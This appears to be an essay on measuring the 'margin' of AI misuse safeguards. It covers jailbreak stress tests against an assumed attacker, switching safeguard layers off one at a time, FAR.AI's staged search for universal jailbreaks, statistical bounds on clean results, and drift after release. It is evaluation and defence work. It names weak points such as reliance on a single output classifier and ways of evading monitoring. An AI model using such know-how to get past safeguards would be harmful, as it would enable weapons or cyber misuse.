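Testers first state the assumed attacker's hours, money, number of queries, skill and access. This description corresponds to the design basis. Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, supports this step, treating misuse risk as partly a result of attackers' motivations, resources and constraints. Clymer and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count an attempt as serious only after more than two weeks of work.

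The testers then check that the safeguards hold against that attacker, in the form that customers will use. If they do, the testers raise one resource at a time and keep the others at the assumed level. They record the first narrow jailbreak and the first universal one, and which layer gave way. They go on until something breaks, because a test that stops earlier gives only a lower limit. The margin is a ratio:

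margin = effort at which the safeguard breaks ÷ effort of the assumed attacker.

A margin of 1 means the safeguard breaks exactly where the company assumed attackers would stop, and a margin below 1 means it fails against the assumed attacker.

Next, the testers go back to the assumed level and switch the layers off one at a time, then in combination. This is necessary because one layer can hide the failure of another. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, the classifiers had hidden the loss of the model's own refusals. Finally, the company lists the measures that would move each cliff edge, carries out some of them and repeats the test.

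Parts of this are already official advice. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, has five steps. Developers state what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe their planned safeguards, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The institute wants outsiders to gather or check some of the evidence, and would like developers to publish a version of the final justification, redacted where necessary. These steps check whether the safeguards meet a stated requirement. The stress test would also search for the point beyond that requirement at which they fail.

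### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company assumes an attacker who programs well, has never looked for jailbreaks, and has 40 hours, $2,000, 5,000 queries and an ordinary customer account. Several teams that fit this description try to break the safeguards while the company raises one resource at a time. The table gives the median result.

| Resource raised | Assumed attacker | First narrow jailbreak | First universal jailbreak | Margin, narrow | Margin, universal |
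|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 40 | 70 | 160 | 1.8 | 4 |
| Money | $2,000 | $9,000 | $10,000 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Queries | 5,000 | 6,000 | 60,000 | 1.2 | 12 |

When the teams get more time, the safeguards fail gradually, and the company would see many narrow jailbreaks before a universal one. When the teams get more money, the safeguards fail abruptly, even though the margin of 5 looks comfortable. Testers who stopped at $8,000 would have found nothing, but with another $2,000 they could have jailbroken the whole domain, perhaps because the extra money pays for enough computing power to run an automated search.

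Skill and access have no natural unit, so the testers raise them in steps. Teams with years of jailbreaking experience, but otherwise the same resources, find a universal jailbreak in 25 hours. The assumed attacker has 40 hours, so the safeguards fail after one step up in skill. A team with a trusted customer's account, for which the company has turned off some classifiers, needs five hours. Publishing only the margin of 4 for hours would leave out both results.

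The median also overstates what the company can promise. Suppose the teams' times vary with an *R* of 0.5, and *U* is 0.3 because there were few teams and they may not resemble real attackers. The earthquake formula then reduces the median of 160 hours to 43 hours, the amount of work at which the company can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a universal jailbreak is at most 5 per cent. The margin based on 43 hours is about 1.1.

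The teams then repeat the search with one safeguard switched off each time.

| Safeguard switched off | Median time to a universal jailbreak | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 hours | 4 |
| Input classifier | 150 hours | 3.8 |
| Refusal training | 140 hours | 3.5 |
| Account monitoring | 90 hours | 2.3 |
| Output classifier | 12 hours | 0.3 |

Nearly all the protection comes from the output classifier. If a software error switched it off, or someone found a way past it, the safeguards would fail against the assumed attacker. Strengthening the input classifier would do little about this. Adding a second output classifier that works differently might raise the last figure from 12 hours to 60, a margin of 1.5 with the original switched off. The company would have to rerun the test to find out, and check that the new classifier doesn't block too many harmless requests.

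Real attackers can also exceed the assumptions in several ways at once. An attacker with twice the time may well have twice the money, so the teams should try some combinations. A safeguard that survives 80 hours and $4,000 in separate tests may fail when an attacker has both.

### From effort to risk

A margin of 4 could be ample or worthless, depending on how many people are willing to work four times as hard as the company assumed. Clymer and colleagues deal with this by turning red-teaming results into an estimate of risk. They need an estimate of how an attacker's chance of success would grow with time spent if the model had no safeguards. They then add the time that the safeguards cost:

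*P*(with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *P*(without safeguards, after *r*/*Q* days).

Here *r* is the number of harmful requests the attacker gets answered, and *Q* is the number an attacker would make each day without safeguards. The red team measures *E*(*r*), the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for all *r* requests. The safeguards reduce risk by making some people give up first, but they don't change what an attacker can eventually learn.

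Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten people a year attempt an attack, each needs 100 answers, and someone who gets all 100 has a 1 per cent chance of causing large-scale harm. Without safeguards an attacker gets five answers a day.

| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20 | 50% | 0.050 |
| Universal jailbreak after 5 days | 25 | 45% | 0.045 |
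| Narrow jailbreaks that take 60 days in all | 80 | 10% | 0.010 |

Safeguards that fall to a universal jailbreak after five days remove only a tenth of the risk, while safeguards that force attackers to spend 60 days on narrow searches remove four fifths. To find how much risk the model adds, the company subtracts the successes it would expect if nobody had access to the model. If it would expect 0.005 successes a year, the model adds 0.005 a year with the stronger safeguards and 0.040 with the weaker ones. The company then compares the result with a limit it set in advance.

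Clymer and colleagues try to err on the side of caution. Their red-teamers are better at evading safeguards than the assumed attacker, have at least the same resources, may buy jailbreaks on black markets, and hold no shares in the company. They may also work through the requests in any order, starting with the easiest. But the model rests on experts' guesses about how many people would attempt misuse and how long they would persist. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and acknowledge that it works poorly for harms that need only a few answers or happen within days. It is probably most useful for comparing safeguards, since the same doubtful guesses apply to each.

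### FAR.AI's leaderboard and minimum standard

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 is the closest thing to a common measure of companies' safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI used 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks, built from 67 techniques that were mostly adapted from public sources and can be combined in hundreds of millions of ways. The researchers tried the attacks on 360 harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

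Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers used three rounds. In the first, they tested each combination on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least four. In the second, they tested the remaining combinations on 24 new requests and kept those that worked on at least half. In the third, they tested the rest on all 72 requests in the domain, and a combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three-quarters of them.

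FAR.AI calculated the price of a universal jailbreak in two ways. The simple method divides the money spent on testing a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which gives the headline figures of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The second method estimates what a careful attacker would spend to find just one, including the cost of confirming that it works reliably, and gives less credit to near-duplicates. By that method, Grok costs $102 to $206, depending on the domain, and Gemini $307 to $581. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried, but the order of the domains changed. Cybersecurity was Grok's cheapest domain by the simple method, at $24, but by the second method it was the most expensive of the four domains in which the random search found anything.

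The figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, more than $14,200, is an estimated lower bound on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak, because testing found none. The estimate uses the rule of three: if an event has not happened in *n* independent tries, then with 95 per cent confidence it happens in no more than about 3 tries out of *n*. A thousand random combinations failed, so at most about three in a thousand would work. At that rate, finding one would cost roughly $14,200 on average, though a lucky attacker could pay much less.

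FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 figure wherever the random search found nothing, including for Grok 4.5 on biology. The figure therefore reflects the size of the search and can't be used to rank those models. It is less than half the $30,000 limit for the assumed attacker in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. Against that attacker, FAR.AI's best result shows a margin of at least 0.47, which doesn't establish that the safeguards would hold. Raising that minimum would require a larger search.

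The automatic graders also missed some jailbreaks. People who checked a sample of 600 answers found that the graders had overlooked 23.6 per cent of the true successes, and a third of those in biology. Such misses can keep an effective jailbreak below the 75 per cent threshold for biology. One that always worked would score only about 67 per cent if the graders missed a third of its successes. The misses must vary between jailbreaks, because ten expert-guided attacks did pass the threshold on the older Grok 4.3, but the absence of universal biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 is still weaker evidence than it looks. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but argue that this doesn't change the comparison between models.

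FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard alongside the results. A model meets it if none of these known techniques, or easily found combinations of them, can reliably get practical help with weapons or cyberattacks. The developer is expected to use defences that others already run, such as separate filters on requests and answers and monitors that read the model's reasoning and activations. Timm and colleagues stress that only failure is conclusive, because a model that passes may still have weaknesses that the standard doesn't cover. The largest omission is attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which they left for later versions because of the cost. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, says that this is deliberately not the hardest possible test. Like a design-basis check, it tests against an assumed load, in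 this case public techniques.

### What a clean result proves

The rule of three applies to hours as well as attempts. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on their final system without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. If such jailbreaks turned up at random, once every *m* hours on average, the chance of finding none in 1,736 hours would be

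e^(−1736/*m*).

This equals 5 per cent when *m* is about 580. So the result rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate faster than about one universal jailbreak every 580 hours. It is compatible with that rate, and also with no such jailbreak existing. The table shows the highest chance of success consistent with the result for attackers who work for a given time.

| Hours of attack | Highest chance of a universal jailbreak |
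|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 30 | 5% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 500 | 58% |
| 1,736 | 95% |

By the criterion used in earthquake engineering, 1,736 hours of testing without a failure support high confidence of a low probability of failure for only about 30 hours of attack. Those hours can be spread across many people. If 100 people each spent 40 hours attacking the system, the test result would still be consistent with about seven discoveries among them, and once one person published a discovery, everyone else could use it.

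Proving a margin by clean testing therefore takes a great many hours. To be 95 per cent confident that an attacker has no more than a 5 per cent chance of success, testers need about 58 times as many hours without a break as the attacker has. That is about 2,300 hours for an assumed attacker with 40 hours, and about 7,000 to show a margin of 3. A test that ends in a break is more useful, because several teams' breaking times give a direct estimate of the median and the spread.

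These calculations assume a constant success rate, so that a tester's hundredth hour is no more likely to succeed than the first. But people learn, and the only such universal jailbreak of the earlier exchange classifier took 100 hours to find. If the 1,736 hours came from 50 people working about 35 hours each, we would learn very little about what one person could do in 200. Companies could easily publish how the hours were divided among testers, which would make the meaning of the total much clearer. Cunningham and colleagues also estimated the hours from request logs, in five-minute blocks, so the total may omit some of the time testers spent planning.

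The calculation also assumes that real attackers resemble the testers, but the outside experts who broke the two-stage system were clearly better than the testers. If the one jailbreak that worked on most of the questions counts as a break, the testers had one success in 1,736 hours. At the same confidence level, the true rate could then be as high as one every 370 hours.

### New methods and cheap automated attacks

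A safeguard can lose its whole margin overnight when somebody publishes a new attack method. A margin of 4 that the company measured the week before would have been correct at the time but useless afterward.

That is a serious limit on the ratio, which should carry a date and expire, but the stress test doesn't depend on the ratio alone. Nuclear operators assume the loss of each protection without first estimating how likely it is. AI testers can likewise assume that a universal jailbreak has leaked, give it to a team, and measure how many requests the team completes before monitoring notices and how long the repair takes. The company would then know what protection it would have left if its margin vanished. Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep searching after release, using any methods that attackers could find or buy. If an estimate shows the risk heading past the limit, the developer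 has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

Automation makes hours of human work a poor measure of effort. The AI Security Institute's automated attack of February 2026, for example, cost about $330 to run and took 660,000 queries. That is about a sixth of the invented attacker's $2,000 budget, a margin of 0.17, but 132 times the attacker's limit of 5,000 queries.

The two ratios measure different obstacles, and testers should report both. A criminal can easily get $330, but may have trouble sending 660,000 queries unnoticed, because classifiers would flag many of them. The institute's accounts were exempt from banning, so the attack doesn't show whether monitoring would have stopped a criminal. For automated attacks, the most informative test would leave banning switched on and count how many accounts the attacker lost. Testers should also report development costs separately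 from running costs, since anyone who obtains a finished method pays only to run it.

### Safeguards that change after release

A margin measured at launch may no longer be accurate a month later. SecureBio now runs its BioTIER prompts on many companies' models at regular intervals to see how the models' behaviour changes, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports the early results.

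Between early October and early November 2026, the share of hazardous prompts that xAI's Grok 4.7 refused fell from 88.5 to about 80 per cent. In SecureBio's earlier tests, the refusal rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro had risen from 46 to 74 per cent. At first the model itself declined, but later a system around it blocked nearly all the refused prompts, so Google had probably added or tightened a classifier. Neither model's name changed, so a customer, or a government relying on a test from the launch, would have had no reason to notice the difference.

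Claude Opus 5.5 changed in a way that may matter more for the margin. On 29 October it answered 37.3 per cent of the harmless and borderline prompts, and a week later 56.7 per cent. It still refused about 99 per cent of the hazardous ones. This is an improvement for ordinary users, but if the company achieved it by narrowing an over-blocking band, the margin may have shrunk, and testing with a fixed set of undisguised questions can't reveal that.

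Regular static tests are cheap, so a company could run them every week and repeat the expensive test after any sudden change in the results. It could also repeat the full test whenever it changes a classifier's threshold or replaces the model. This would not catch everything, as Opus 5.5 shows, but it would catch a fall like Grok's within days. Outsiders such as SecureBio can run the cheap tests without the company's help, and the company can't quietly stop those tests as easily as its own.

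### Whether to publish the margin

Publishing a safeguard's margin might help attackers choose a target. Anyone can see from FAR.AI's headline prices that Grok 4.5 was far cheaper to break than Claude Fable 5. Publishing a more detailed stress test would be more dangerous, since it might reveal that a service relies almost entirely on its output classifier or that its safeguards collapse once an attacker spends more than $10,000.

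FAR.AI publishes the results but withholds the methods. It gave the affected companies an unredacted report before the release and offers it to governments, safety institutes and established researchers on request. The European regulators used a similar rule for nuclear plants. Withholding the methods does less to stop attackers from using the ranking to find a weak model, but they can also find one by trying several. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that anyone could find the parts of some successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes of searching. Customers and governments can't test models as easily, so they probably gain more from the comparison than attackers do, provided the companies have had time to fix the worst weaknesses.

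Secrecy makes more sense for the layer-by-layer results. A regulator or an institute could see them in full and publish only the date of the test and whether the margin was below 1, between 1 and 3, or above 3. Bands would also remove some of the false precision of a ratio estimated from a handful of teams.

The easier way for a company to inflate its margin is to assume a weak attacker. If a safeguard takes 160 hours to break, its margin is 4 against an assumed attacker who spends 40 hours, but 16 against one who spends 10. The Green critics of the nuclear tests complained about the same freedom when they pointed out that nobody had defined "robustness". A company that publishes a margin should also publish the assumed attacker and the breaking effort in plain units, and an outside body should set at least one assumed attacker for all companies. Without a common attacker, readers could compare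 a company's margin only with its own earlier figures, and only if the company had kept the same assumptions.
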